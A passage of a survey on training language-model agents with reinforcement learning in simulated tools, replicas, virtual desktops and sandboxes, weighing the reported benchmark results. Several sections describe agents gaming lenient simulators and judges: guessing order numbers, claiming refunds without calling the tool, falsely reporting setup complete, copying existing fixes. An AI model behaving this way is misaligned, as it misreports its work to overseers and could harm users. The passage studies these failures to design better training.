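| τ²-Bench, retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon result is the most informative, because its tasks, such as managing servers or grading coursework, have little to do with selling computer parts. The agent also became more reliable, completing 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10 before training.

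Mehta and colleagues attribute the results to Corecraft's realism, variety and carefully written criteria. But they did not train the same model in a simpler environment, so it is unclear whether those qualities mattered or other practice with tools would have worked as well. Surge AI also has an interest in the answer because it develops such environments.

Corecraft needed experts to write its tasks and annotators to fill its database. EnvScaler, AWM and AutoForge automate this work by having language models write the tools' code and create the data. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model*, point out that this process is complicated and uses expensive proprietary models. They add that the finished tasks stay the same, so they may be too easy for one agent and too hard for another.

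### Training on invented replies

Simia, a system built by Li, Inan and colleagues, uses simulation for both stages of training. For the imitation stage, GPT-5 and o4-mini read an example attempt and wrote a new one in a single pass, including the customer's messages, the agent's actions and the tools' replies. This turned about 5,000 examples of airline and retail support into 90,000 simulated attempts. For the RL stage, o4-mini answered the agent's calls one at a time and then judged whether the attempt had succeeded.

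These are average scores on the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench:

| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None of the training below | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation of the 5,000 original examples | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation of simulated attempts | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | The same, followed by RL with simulated tools | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None of the training below | 36.9% |
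| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitation of simulated attempts | 58.9% |
| xLAM-2-70B | Specialised for tool use by another team | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o | As released | 54.2% |

Simia's 32-billion-parameter model outscored a specialised model more than twice its size. But nearly all the improvement came from imitation, and RL added less than 2 points to the smaller model's score. The original examples also closely resembled the test's airline and retail tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would handle unfamiliar tools.

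The researchers compared simulated and code-backed RL on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks involving documents, calendars and email. A 7-billion-parameter model first learned by imitation, then trained with RL either on OfficeBench's own software or on o4-mini's simulation of it. RL with the original software raised the model's score from 57.8% to 60.8% on tasks that use two applications, and from 27.3% to 28.6% on tasks that use three. RL with simulated tools raised the same scores to 64.7% and 34.5%. The percentages are consistent with tests of 51 and 55 tasks, so simulation led by only about two or three tasks on each.

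The simulated tools may have helped by giving better explanations. When the agent tried to schedule a meeting at a bad time, OfficeBench's software returned a fixed error message, while the o4-mini simulator returned a message explaining that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. Such explanations make the simulator more useful for teaching the agent but less faithful to the real software. An agent that gets used to them could struggle with a real calendar that only reports an error.

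o4-mini is also an expensive way to answer millions of calls. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTM*, trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters to imitate more than 20,000 tools. They used it to train one search agent and used a commercial search service to train another, then tested both with the real service. The agents started at 32.8% and reached similar peaks, 41.8% with simulated search and 42.4% with real search.

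Each training step took 105 seconds with GTM's simulated search and 661 seconds with real search. Most of this difference probably came from the real search service's limit of 40 requests per minute, because GTM answered a single query only about twice as fast. A developer who paid for a higher limit would save less time by switching to GTM.

### A simulator trained on recorded attempts

In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built DreamGym's simulator by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,600 to 5,200 recorded attempts from each of three environments. At every step, the simulator receives the task, the history and a few similar steps from earlier attempts. It reasons about what the agent's action would do, then writes the next state and the reward. The states are short descriptions, such as a list of products and buttons, instead of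 full web pages.

The simulator also writes new versions of tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, because an agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same result. Without the new tasks, an agent's score on the simulated shop WebShop fell from 63.9% to 57.3%.

Chen and colleagues compared training in the original environments, training only in the simulator, and training in the simulator, then briefly in the original environments. The scores below are averages for three small models trained with GRPO. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text.

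| Test | Original environment, 80,000 steps | Simulator only | Simulator, then 5,000 steps in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.4% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| ALFWorld | 72.0% | 66.5% | 74.4% |
| WebArena | 6.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |

Training only in the simulator matched training in the original environment on WebShop but scored 5.5 points lower on ALFWorld. On WebShop, a warm start in the simulator beat training only in the original environment by 8 points and used one sixteenth as many steps in the original environment.

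The saving is smaller than those counts suggest, because they leave out the recorded attempts used to train the simulator. Chen and colleagues say that an attempt often has about ten steps, so the 3,600 attempts recorded for WebShop would add roughly 36,000 steps. Still, a developer may already have such recordings and can reuse a simulator to train several agents.

In the WebArena comparison, simulation beat an unusually weak alternative. The researchers could run only four WebArena servers, so the agent made at most four attempts at once. They reset the servers by hand after each pass through the tasks, and kept attempts that had failed to run properly or that WebArena's own checks had misjudged. The simulator had learned from successful attempts by some of the best WebArena agents. The result suggests that simulation helps when the original environment is hard to run at scale, not that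 a simulated WebArena trains agents better than a well-run real one. Success rates also remained low. Chen and colleagues write that their agents exceeded 30%, but their results table gives 9.1% to 14.5%.

They also offer a mathematical argument about which of a simulator's errors matter. They show that an agent's improvement in the original environment is at least its improvement in the simulator, minus a penalty for large training updates and a second penalty for the simulator's errors:

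2 × [ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)²]

ε_R is the largest error in the reward for any action in any state, and ε_P is the largest error in the probabilities of what happens next. R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The formula has no term for the details of a page's code, which the simulator's short descriptions leave out. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that a simulator needs accurate rewards and believable consequences, but not a perfect copy of the original.

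The guarantee is too weak to settle the matter. If R_max is 1 and γ is 0.9, an error of one percentage point in the rewards lowers the guaranteed improvement by 0.2, while the same error in predicting what happens next lowers it by 3.6. An agent can't improve by more than 1 on a task that gives a reward of 1 for success, so the second error alone would make the guarantee useless. The agents did much better than the guaranteed minimum. The formula still suggests that errors about what happens next can be especially harmful, and language models often make them when an action changes stored data.

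### How often the simulated state is wrong

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured these errors on 400 tool calls from EnvScaler's code-backed environments. They ran the code to record the true results. They then gave seven leading models the current database, the call and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and the changes to the database. The models answered without extended reasoning.

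All seven were almost perfect when the call changed nothing. They did much worse when it did change something.

| Changes to the database | Correct predictions, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

Cancelling the kettle order makes at least three changes, to the order's status, the refund and the stock. The kind of change matters as well as the number. Models did well when a call repeated one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates on a rental calendar, but badly on calls like verifying a login code, which changes five different items.

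The reply was often right even when the predicted database was wrong. For four of the models, this happened in 50 to 64% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. The agent would see a normal confirmation that its order was cancelled and discover the database error only if a later reply depended on it.

Some of the failures are unfair to count. The login call also records the time of verification, which no model could predict exactly, and a slightly wrong time would rarely affect the agent. The simulators in Simia and DreamGym also reason before they reply, and stronger models have appeared since the test. But the test was easier than real simulation in some ways. The models had the tool's code, and they were given a correct database for every call, so one mistake could not lead to another. The scores show where simulators are weakest, but not how often a whole simulated attempt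 goes wrong.

Liu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model specifically for this task. It predicted the database correctly for 45.3% of all calls, slightly more than the best larger model's 42.3%. But its accuracy was only 2% when there were five changes, so specialised training did not solve the problem.

### Do code-backed environments train better agents?

These errors suggest that agents might learn more from environments written in code. Tang and colleagues compared several training methods on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. In their method, TRUSTEE, another copy of Qwen3-8B wrote the tasks, simulated the customer and the tools, and judged the agent's attempts.

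| Method | Environment | BFCL, multi-turn | τ²-Bench, airline | τ²-Bench, retail | τ²-Bench, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 39.9% | 24.0% | 43.0% | 15.8% |
| EnvScaler | Code-backed | 44.5% | 24.0% | 42.1% | 8.8% |
| AWM | Code-backed | 39.8% | 30.0% | 36.8% | 12.3% |
| Simia | Model-played | 2.0% | 38.0% | 35.1% | 3.5% |
| TRUSTEE | Model-played | 46.4% | 26.0% | 45.6% | 17.5% |

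Neither design is clearly better. TRUSTEE improved on all four tests and took 30 hours to train, compared with 170 for EnvScaler. But many of the differences are small, and with a 4-billion-parameter agent EnvScaler did better than TRUSTEE on three of the four. Simia's agent got much better at airline tasks and worse at everything else, which supports the suspicion that it had learned narrow skills. Part of its collapse on BFCL could come from mismatched tool-call formats. The researchers were testing their own method against its rivals, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

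The tasks may explain why model-played tools did so well. TRUSTEE's tasks required one to three tool calls, which gave the simulator few chances to contradict itself. Its tools came from a public marketplace and covered subjects such as weather and social media. Tang and colleagues argue that it hardly matters whether a simulated weather service reports the true temperature in Seattle, because the agent is learning to choose the right tool, enter the right city and date, and read the answer. This argument is reasonable for looking things up but less convincing for a series of refunds and cancellations, where each correct action depends on what the earlier ones changed.

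### Combining rules, a model and stored responses

A developer can also combine the two designs. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, built an environment with descriptions of 50,011 real tools and 241,949 recorded requests and responses. It handles calls with three components:

- Rules check that the tool exists and that the call has the required information in the right format. They also deliberately return some errors, such as a network failure or a message that the agent has made too many requests.
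- A 14-billion-parameter model, trained on the recorded requests and responses, writes replies to valid calls.
- A store holds the real responses and the model's earlier replies, so the environment can reuse them.

If the agent calls `cancel_order` without an order number, the rules reject the call, so catching the mistake doesn't depend on a language model. The deliberate errors let the agent practice handling failures that a simulator might otherwise leave out. Storing responses saves computation and gives repeated calls the same answer, much like the list of earlier answers that Lyu and colleagues used.

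However, a reused answer can be out of date, as it can when replaying a shopping cart. If the system looks up saved answers by the request alone, then after the agent cancels order 1042, it will return a list of open orders saved earlier that still includes that order. Avoiding this requires a record of what the agent has changed, which a code-backed environment already has.

Yue and colleagues used this environment to train a 4-billion-parameter agent to plan its calls and make several at once. On ToolBench, a test of finding and using unfamiliar tools, its success rate rose from 22.1% to 31.9% after imitation and 49.7% after RL. On the 50 tasks of a second test, API-Bank, it rose from 16% to 20% and then 24%. The agent clearly learned from simulated tools, but the main results don't include one trained on live tools, so they don't show whether live tools would have produced a better agent,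 or by how much.

### How agents exploit a lenient simulator

An agent can learn behaviour that works only because the simulator is too forgiving. If the model simulating the environment invents an order for any number it receives, the agent can succeed by guessing order numbers, which takes fewer steps than looking them up. On a real system, guessing would produce errors or cancel a stranger's order.

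A lenient judge creates a similar problem. If it reads only the conversation, it may pass an agent that reports a refund without calling the refund tool. The risk is greater when the same model plays the tools and judges the result, as in Simia and TRUSTEE, because it may make the same mistake twice. If it lets the agent cancel an order that has already shipped, it will later judge from a record in which the cancellation succeeded, with no database to check that record against.

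Tang and colleagues tested TRUSTEE's judge on 410 attempts, most of which they knew to be right or wrong. It approved 93% of the correct ones, but 28% of the attempts it approved were wrong according to the reference labels. Some of those labels were mistaken, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

Even occasional leniency by the judge can have a large effect under GRPO. If every attempt in a group fails but the judge approves one, training reinforces whatever behavior led to the approval. This matters most on hard tasks, where there are few real successes to outweigh the false one.

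TRUSTEE gives a negative reward to any attempt in which the agent never calls a tool, so the agent can't succeed by talking alone. The judge is given the customer's hidden goal and the tools the task should require. At first, the agent only has to meet that goal. As it improves, it must also use the expected tools correctly, avoid making things up, avoid redundant calls and work efficiently.

When Tang and colleagues applied all the criteria throughout training, the agent scored 43.1% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, compared with 46.4% when they introduced the criteria gradually. Some early leniency therefore seems useful, probably because a weak agent would otherwise receive too few rewards to learn from.

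Yue and colleagues dealt with a different loophole when training ParaAgent. They rewarded the agent for putting its tool calls in a sensible order and following its own plan, but a plan can be orderly and still leave out a tool that the task needs. They therefore multiplied the planning reward by a score for the final result, so that a failed attempt earned nothing for its plan. Without this condition, success on ToolBench fell from 49.7% to 40.6%, which they attribute to rewards for orderly but incomplete plans.

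A simulator can also make a task too easy by giving away the answer. When GTM simulated searches, it received the correct answer to each question and used it to write the results. ZeroSearch's simulator did the same when writing useful documents. A badly worded query could therefore return just what the agent needed, which gave the agent less reason to learn to write good queries.

This may have contributed to a failure in another GTM experiment. Ren and colleagues trained an agent to use a document-retrieval tool unlike any in GTM's own training data. With simulated results, the agent's accuracy rose to 34% after 40 training steps and then collapsed. The researchers attribute the collapse to accumulated errors in the simulation.

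They avoided the collapse by switching to the real tool after 30 steps. The agent then reached 41% by step 100, about the same as an agent that had used the real tool throughout. DreamGym takes the same approach with its 5,000 steps in the original environment. Real responses can correct habits that only a forgiving simulator rewards, but the developer needs to switch before those habits become established. Switching early also saves less time. Ren and colleagues report that their combined method was only about 15% faster, compared with the sixfold speed-up from simulating every search.

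## Virtual desktops, phones and code sandboxes

A language model that simulates a spreadsheet program has to guess how the program would respond. Developers can avoid this by installing the real program and letting the agent use it. Operating systems are likewise easy to copy because the copy runs the same code as the original. A shop's website is harder to copy because its code is on the shop's servers, so developers have to build a replica.

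Developers run these copies mainly in virtual machines or containers. A virtual machine imitates a computer's hardware, so it can run ordinary Windows, Ubuntu or Android. A container, which is lighter, gives programs their own files and processes but shares the core of the host computer's operating system.

Software that depends on the network can't be copied exactly. A spreadsheet program works the same offline, but a banking app needs the bank's servers. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) lists about 16,600 programs that people in the US use at work. Only about 3,400 met the paper's conditions for practice: they were free, had a graphical interface, and needed neither an online account nor hardware that the researchers couldn't simulate. A large company could buy licences, so more programs could be used than these numbers suggest. But for many of the others, the agent's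 developer would have to build a replica or have the agent practise on a similar program.

### Snapshots, resets and checks on the final state

Suppose the task is to show column D of a spreadsheet in euros. The developer installs the spreadsheet program, opens the file and saves a snapshot, which is a stored copy of the whole machine. The developer then starts eight machines from that snapshot, so the agent can make eight attempts from the same starting state, which GRPO requires them to share. Deleting the machines afterwards undoes everything the agent did inside them.

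Snapshots are hard to maintain because they are difficult to inspect, and changing part of one usually means repeating the setup by hand. Aggarwal and colleagues replaced them with three scripts, which install the program, fill it with realistic data and set up the task. Their software stores the result of each stage, so a new task for the same program only requires running the last script. They ran more than 400 environments at once.

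Code sandboxes run in even larger numbers. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, with up to 11,858 running at once. In the sampled runs, sandboxes spent 74 to 91% of their time waiting for the model to choose its next action. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took advantage of this idle time by running 252 sandboxes on the spare capacity of the computer that trained the model, so they needed no extra machines.

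Desktop environments can also be made cheaper without weakening the training if they share a runtime, the supporting software they need to run. In *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), RL with a shared runtime improved an agent by 3.88 percentage points on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, compared with 3.87 points in ordinary containers.

Reusing a sandbox is riskier than deleting it. Restoring the project's files does not remove packages that an earlier attempt installed or stop programs it left running. Amazon's service therefore records the installed packages, running processes and several other parts of the original state. It restores those parts before each reuse, and reuses a sandbox only for grading and at most eight times.

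The reward check can read the machine's files directly. For the spreadsheet task, a program opens the saved file and checks the format of column D. For a coding task, Amazon's system copies the agent's changes into a separate sandbox and runs the project's tests there, so nothing else the agent left behind affects the result.

Wang and colleagues automated how such checks are written for CUA-Gym, using two virtual machines and two coding agents. The first agent writes scripts that put one machine in the starting state and the other in the finished state. The second agent sees the task and the two machines, but not the scripts, and writes the reward check. The system keeps the task only if the check returns 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished one. Wang and colleagues separated the two jobs because an agent that does both tends to check whether someone repeated the steps in its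 own scripts rather than whether the task is done.

A check can pass this test and still be incomplete. It may give full marks to an agent that deletes a folder and then recreates it with the same contents, although this habit could lose somebody's files on a real computer.

### From emulated phones to thousands of desktops

The early project *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent on up to 64 emulated Android phones connected to the live web. Its tasks included finding a product on a shopping website, and a language model judged the results. A model that had only imitated human demonstrations succeeded 17.7% of the time. After RL, the success rate was 67.2%.

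The researchers could return each phone to its home screen, but the websites it visited kept changing. They trained an agent on attempts from June 1 to 3 and tested it from June 7 to 11. Its performance gradually declined, while the performance of a copy that kept training on new attempts held steady. The test covered one set of shopping tasks over a few days, so the rate of decline may not be typical, but it shows that an agent trained on an accurate simulation of a phone can still fall behind changes to live websites.

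Later projects gave agents more tasks that stay on the machine. *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on Ubuntu desktops, with tasks such as copying a picture from an image editor into a document. The virtual machines froze and lost their network connections when many ran at once, so the researchers put slimmed-down versions inside containers and spread them over many computers. This let them run several thousand simultaneously.

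Their best agent, with 9 billion parameters, scored 48.9% on OSWorld, compared with 42.9% for an OpenAI agent of the time. They report that RL improved performance by 66%, which implies a score of about 29% before RL. The agent could also call commands written for particular programs instead of clicking through menus, so its lead over other agents doesn't come from the training environment alone.

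ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes several thousand virtual machines running Windows, Ubuntu and Android. An agent can download a file in the browser and process it from the command line on the same machine. The trained agent scored 47.5% on OSWorld, up from 42.5% for its predecessor, and 73.3% on AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks. ByteDance also trained it on browser games, and replaced the browser's timing functions so that developers could speed up or pause a game's clock, which they can't do on a live system.

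These tests also run on virtual devices, so they don't directly measure how well the agents would do on a user's own computer. The difference in performance should be small for a task like formatting a spreadsheet, because the program is the same. It could be much larger for tasks that involve online accounts or company systems.

### Building the applications automatically

By 2026, coding agents were doing much of the setup of these environments. Aggarwal and colleagues used coding agents to prepare 200 programs and more than 10,000 tasks, including work with medical scans and business records. The agents often reported that a program was ready when it was still showing its setup screen or contained placeholder data. A second agent therefore checked screenshots and logs and sent back a list of faults.

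The researchers then trained a model with 2 billion parameters to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts. The trained model outperformed models twice its size and improved at using programs it had not been trained on. Because the model learned by imitation, these results don't show how well the environments would support RL.

Wang and colleagues used RL to train two models on CUA-Gym's desktop programs and imitation web applications, then tested them on a corrected version of OSWorld and on WebArena's website copies.

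| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before | After | WebArena, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 54.5% | 62.1% | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| 397 billion parameters | 62.2% | 72.6% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

Both models improved more on desktop tasks than on websites. One likely reason is that the agents practised on some of the same desktop programs that the test uses, while WebArena's websites were new to them. The imitation applications also leave out logins, network delays, request limits and rare server failures. Each result comes from a single training run.

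Wang and colleagues also argue that more practice can't replace more varied environments, but their experiment doesn't establish this. When they trained models to imitate 3,000 successful attempts, drawing the attempts from 80 environments instead of 10 helped modestly. Doubling the attempts across the 80 environments helped much more. To test their claim, they would also have needed to double the attempts in the 10 environments, which they did not do.

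*GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared rebuilt phone apps with the live ones. The apps were mini-apps, which run inside the Chinese messaging service WeChat and offer services such as shopping and food delivery. An agent first attempted each task in the real app. A language model then used the screenshots and actions from that attempt to write a small offline version for that one task, with its own database and reward check. The 1,118 offline apps cost $302 in total. About 17% failed their automatic checks after five attempts, but the researchers kept the last version of each so that the offline and live runs would have the same tasks.

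Cao and colleagues trained one agent on the live apps and others on the offline versions, using the same starting model and RL method. People then judged the agents on 149 new tasks in the real apps. The starting model completed 55 tasks (36.9%), the live-trained agent 61, and the best offline-trained agent 63. It is safer to conclude that offline training worked about as well as live training. Cao and colleagues say it outperformed live training, but a difference of two tasks could easily be chance.

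Using the offline apps was also much cheaper. The researchers estimate that renting cloud phones for 12,000 live attempts would cost about $28,000, while the offline apps run on the developer's own machines. Each interaction took 0.42 seconds offline, compared with 4.81 seconds live, but a whole attempt was only about twice as fast.

### Four ways to set up the network

A coding agent can do most of its work inside one container, but it often needs something from outside. For example, to add PDF export to a Python program, it must install a library and read the documentation. The developer can block network access, provide a local mirror of software packages, allow only listed addresses, or leave access open.

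| Network | Installing the library | Reading the documentation | What the developer must prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only if the files are already in the sandbox | Only from saved files | The library, everything it depends on, and its documentation |
| Local mirror | Any package in the mirror | Only from saved files or what comes with the package | A copy of the package registry and any extra documentation |
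| Permitted addresses | If the registry is on the list | If the documentation website is on the list | The list, with exceptions for pages that contain the answer |
| Open access | Yes | Yes | Nothing for this task, but safeguards against cheating and harm |

With no network, the developer has to predict what the agent will need. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training of this kind on about 280 bug-fixing tasks. *LEGO-RL* (2026) similarly puts the software that each task's tests require into the sandbox in advance. This works well when the task comes from an existing project with a known list of libraries, but less well for the PDF task, where the agent might reasonably choose a library that nobody saved. The agent would then fail for a reason unrelated to its ability, as it would when a replay is missing a response.

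A mirror gives the agent more choice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sending package requests to internal mirrors or selected snapshots of a registry. A fixed snapshot also ensures that every attempt gets the same version of a library, even if a new one comes out during training.

A cache takes less preparation. The first time an agent requests a package, the cache fetches it from the real registry and keeps a copy for later requests. *VulnBump* (2026), a test of agents that repair insecure software, uses a cache for Java packages. However, the first request for each package still reaches a server that other people use, so a cache doesn't fully separate training from live systems.

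A list of permitted addresses can include the library's documentation as well as the registry. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained agents in 147 environments and turned the network off where they could. In the other environments, they set rules by website, page and type of request. Such rules can let an agent download from a website but not send anything to it. The system refuses a forbidden request immediately and gives the reason, so the agent doesn't wait for a reply.

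The list has to suit the task. In some of Zarov's coding tasks, the agent had to fix an old version of a project written in Go, and the ordinary Go package service could supply later versions that already contained the fix. The researchers blocked those packages but allowed the rest. They also gave some sandboxes wider access during setup, then tightened the rules before the agent's first command.

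Open access needs the least preparation and lets the agent practise searching for help as it would in real work. It also brings back the problems of training on live websites, such as changing pages and the risk of harming outside systems.

### What coding agents lose without a network

No published study appears to have trained the same coding agent with and without network access and compared the results. Zarov and colleagues write that blocking the network limits what agents can do, but they don't measure by how much.

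Coding agents can learn a lot with little network access. Liu and colleagues blocked outside connections except for a controlled route to software packages. After RL, their 4-billion-parameter model solved 65.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software projects, up from 47.4%. Their 9-billion-parameter model improved from 56.2% to 65.7%. But the agents had no network access during the test either, so the scores don't measure how well they find and use online documentation.

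Blocking the network also makes a few tasks impossible to grade. Liu and colleagues excluded nine of the benchmark's 500 tasks because even the correct solution failed without a connection, often because the project's own tests contacted an outside website. Yan and colleagues found that blocking outgoing traffic changed the verdict on 11 of the 500 correct solutions. Both figures are about 2% of the tasks, and the share would probably be higher for tasks that involve online services.

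Cursor, a company that makes coding software, found a larger drop in tests that Liu and colleagues cite. When Cursor restricted web access and hid each project's later history, one leading model's score on a harder bug-fixing test fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These models had already finished training, so the figures don't show what they would have learned without a network. Much of the drop probably came from blocking access to existing fixes, since the leading model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful solutions.

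To measure the real loss, researchers would have to train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, one with online documentation and one without, and block access to the finished fixes in both runs. They would then have to test both agents, with network access, on libraries that neither had used before. The loss is likely to be small for bugs that an agent can solve from the project's own files, and larger for work that depends on unfamiliar or recently changed software.

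## Why skills carry over to live systems, and where they fail to

Agents that practised on replicas and stored pages improved on the live web, and some that practised with mock tools improved on software they had never used. One theoretical reason is that an agent will do about equally well in a simulation and the real system if the two are close enough. But most substitutes are not that close to the real system, so other factors must explain much of the improvement.

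### A limit on the gap

If an agent attempts the same task in a simulated shop and in the real one, three numbers limit how far apart its success rates can be. The first, H, is the number of steps in an attempt. The second, e, is the largest total variation distance between the two shops' responses to the same action. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two systems give to any set of outcomes. If a click returns "out of stock" 3% of the time in the real shop and 2% of the time in the simulated one, and the shops otherwise agree, the distance is 0.01. The third, c, is the largest share of attempts that the simulation's reward check scores wrongly.

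The argument has four steps:

1. Both attempts start from the same page, so the agent chooses its first action in the same way.
2. Two responses at distance e agree with probability 1 − e if one pairs them up as favourably as possible. Each step therefore adds at most e to the chance that the two attempts have diverged, and after H steps that chance is at most H × e.
3. Attempts that never diverge have the same outcome. Attempts that diverge might succeed in one shop and fail in the other, which is a difference of at most 1. The true success rates therefore differ by at most H × e.
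4. A faulty reward check can add at most c to the difference between the success rate reported in simulation and the real one.

This gives

|simulated success − real success| ≤ H × e + c

With 30 steps, e = 0.01 and c = 0.05, the limit is 30 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.35, so an agent that appears to succeed 80% of the time in simulation might succeed only 45% of the time in the real shop.

The sum is slightly too high, because an attempt that has already diverged can't diverge again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct for this by tracking how much the two systems still overlap at each step. Applied here, their reasoning gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.99^30, or about 0.30. The correction matters more for long tasks. At 150 steps, H × e is 1.5, which puts no limit on the success rate, while 1 − 0.99^150 is about 0.78.

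Training in the simulator can double the loss, because the simulator may overestimate the agent that training produces and underestimate the agent that would have been best in the real shop. Lobel and Parr show that the trained agent can then fall short of the best one by up to twice the limit. The leading 2 in DreamGym's formula, in the earlier discussion of simulated tools, arises in a similar way.

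The basic result, called the simulation lemma, goes back to Kearns and Singh (1998), who designed an algorithm for exploring an unknown environment in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynominal Time*. The algorithm plans with a partial model built from the states it has visited often, so they needed to know how accurate that model had to be. The lemma in their longer article, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning*, limits the error in each transition probability separately and requires more accuracy as the number of states grows. That would make it of little use for websites, which have practically unlimited states.

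Later versions of the lemma avoid counting states. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) first compares the probabilities of whole attempts, then splits the difference into errors at each step. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) adapts the lemma to dialogue agents that can earn a reward at every turn, so earlier errors count more. In a dialogue of H turns, an error counts H times on the first turn and once on the last.

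### Why the worst case rarely happens

Measured gaps are much smaller than the bound allows. ProMMSearchAgent's locally trained agent scored only 1.88 points below its live-trained counterpart, although a stored Wikipedia hardly ever returns the same results as Google. Strictly measured, e was probably close to 1, so the bound guaranteed nothing. It also guarantees nothing for a replica full of invented products, because the replica's pages never exactly match the real shop's.

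The bound is this loose partly because it counts every difference as a possible failure. A different photograph of the kettle counts in full towards e, though it rarely affects whether the agent buys the right one. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) uses a version in which an error counts only if it changes the agent's expected later reward.

The simple version also uses the largest error anywhere in the environment. If a replica's help page is missing, e is 1, even if the agent never opens that page. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead averages the error over the states the agent visits. This average still doesn't account for the fact that an agent can often go back from an unexpected page, or that errors may offset each other, as when search is too easy and checkout is too hard.

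The worst case is realistic when a single mismatch is enough to make the agent fail. To prove that their limit can't be improved, Lobel and Parr construct an environment in which the agent has a small chance at every step of entering a state that gives no reward and that it can't leave. A purchase with many steps would be similar if the website cancels the order after any mistake.

A more common danger is that RL steers the agent towards the simulator's errors, as when an agent learns to guess order numbers. An error that affects 1% of a typical agent's steps may then affect nearly every attempt by the trained agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models that simulate environments, describes a related drift that occurs as agents reach states the simulator was not built for. A developer therefore can't measure e once before training and assume it will stay the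 same.

### Copying one system or teaching a general skill

The bound assumes that the simulator is meant to match one particular system, as Jiang's "digital twin" is. Many substitutes for websites are neither digital twins nor "vibe simulators", whose agents the developer discards. For example, Weblica's shops are invented, but its developers keep the agent and use it on real websites.

A third purpose of these invented shops is to teach skills that work on many websites. For this purpose, giving the agent a wide enough range of shops to practise on matters more than closely copying any one real shop. An agent that has used a price slider, two price boxes and a sorting menu is more likely to understand the next shop's filter than one that has only learned where to click on a single page.

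Roboticists call this approach domain randomisation. A robot's developer can't measure every surface's friction or predict every room's lighting, so the simulator varies them at random during training. The robot can't rely on any one value, and if the range is wide enough, real conditions fall within it. *World Models* (2026), a survey, cites object detectors that learned only from randomised simulated images and then worked on real ones. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Jiang counts domain randomisation as a variation on the digital twin, because the developer still deploys the agent trained in simulation.

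*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers of language-model agents are rediscovering problems that robotics researchers have already studied. It suggests varying what the agent sees, which tools it has, how the tools respond and what success costs. That could mean adding spelling mistakes, near-duplicate tools, timeouts and hidden fees.

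Their paper is a proposal rather than a training experiment, but it cites tests showing how narrow an agent's competence can be. When users wrote in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often chose the right tool but filled in a Chinese value where the tool required an English one. Changing the colours of a practice website would not have prevented these errors, so randomisation helps only if it covers the differences that affect how the agent performs on live systems.

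### Variety against exactness

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of variety. It compares training on many worlds, such as different software projects, apps or websites, with training on many structural variants of one world, which differ in their tools, data formats or reward checks. Both approaches used the same number of environments and the same amount of computation.

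An agent that practised on 64 variants of one software project solved 18.0% of tasks in unfamiliar projects, while one that practised on eight variants of each of eight projects solved 26.1%. In the tests with websites and other tools, success also rose with each increase in the number of worlds.

He and colleagues fitted a power law to each way of adding data. They defined the loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate, so an agent that always succeeds has a loss of zero. If D is the amount of one kind of data, the part of the loss that adding more of it can remove is proportional to D^−α, so a larger α means that adding that kind of data helps more. For the number of worlds, α was 0.44, so doubling that number leaves 2^−0.44, or 74%, of the removable loss.

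| What the developer adds | α | Removable loss eliminated by doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| New worlds | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structural variants of a world | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% |
| Attempts at the same task | 0.11 | 7% |
| New content in the same environment | 0.07 | 5% |

Adding tasks had almost no effect when there were few environments. This suggests that a developer with one detailed replica should build a second before writing thousands more tasks for the first. However, the models were small, at 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers claim only that the ranking is reliable, not the exact values.

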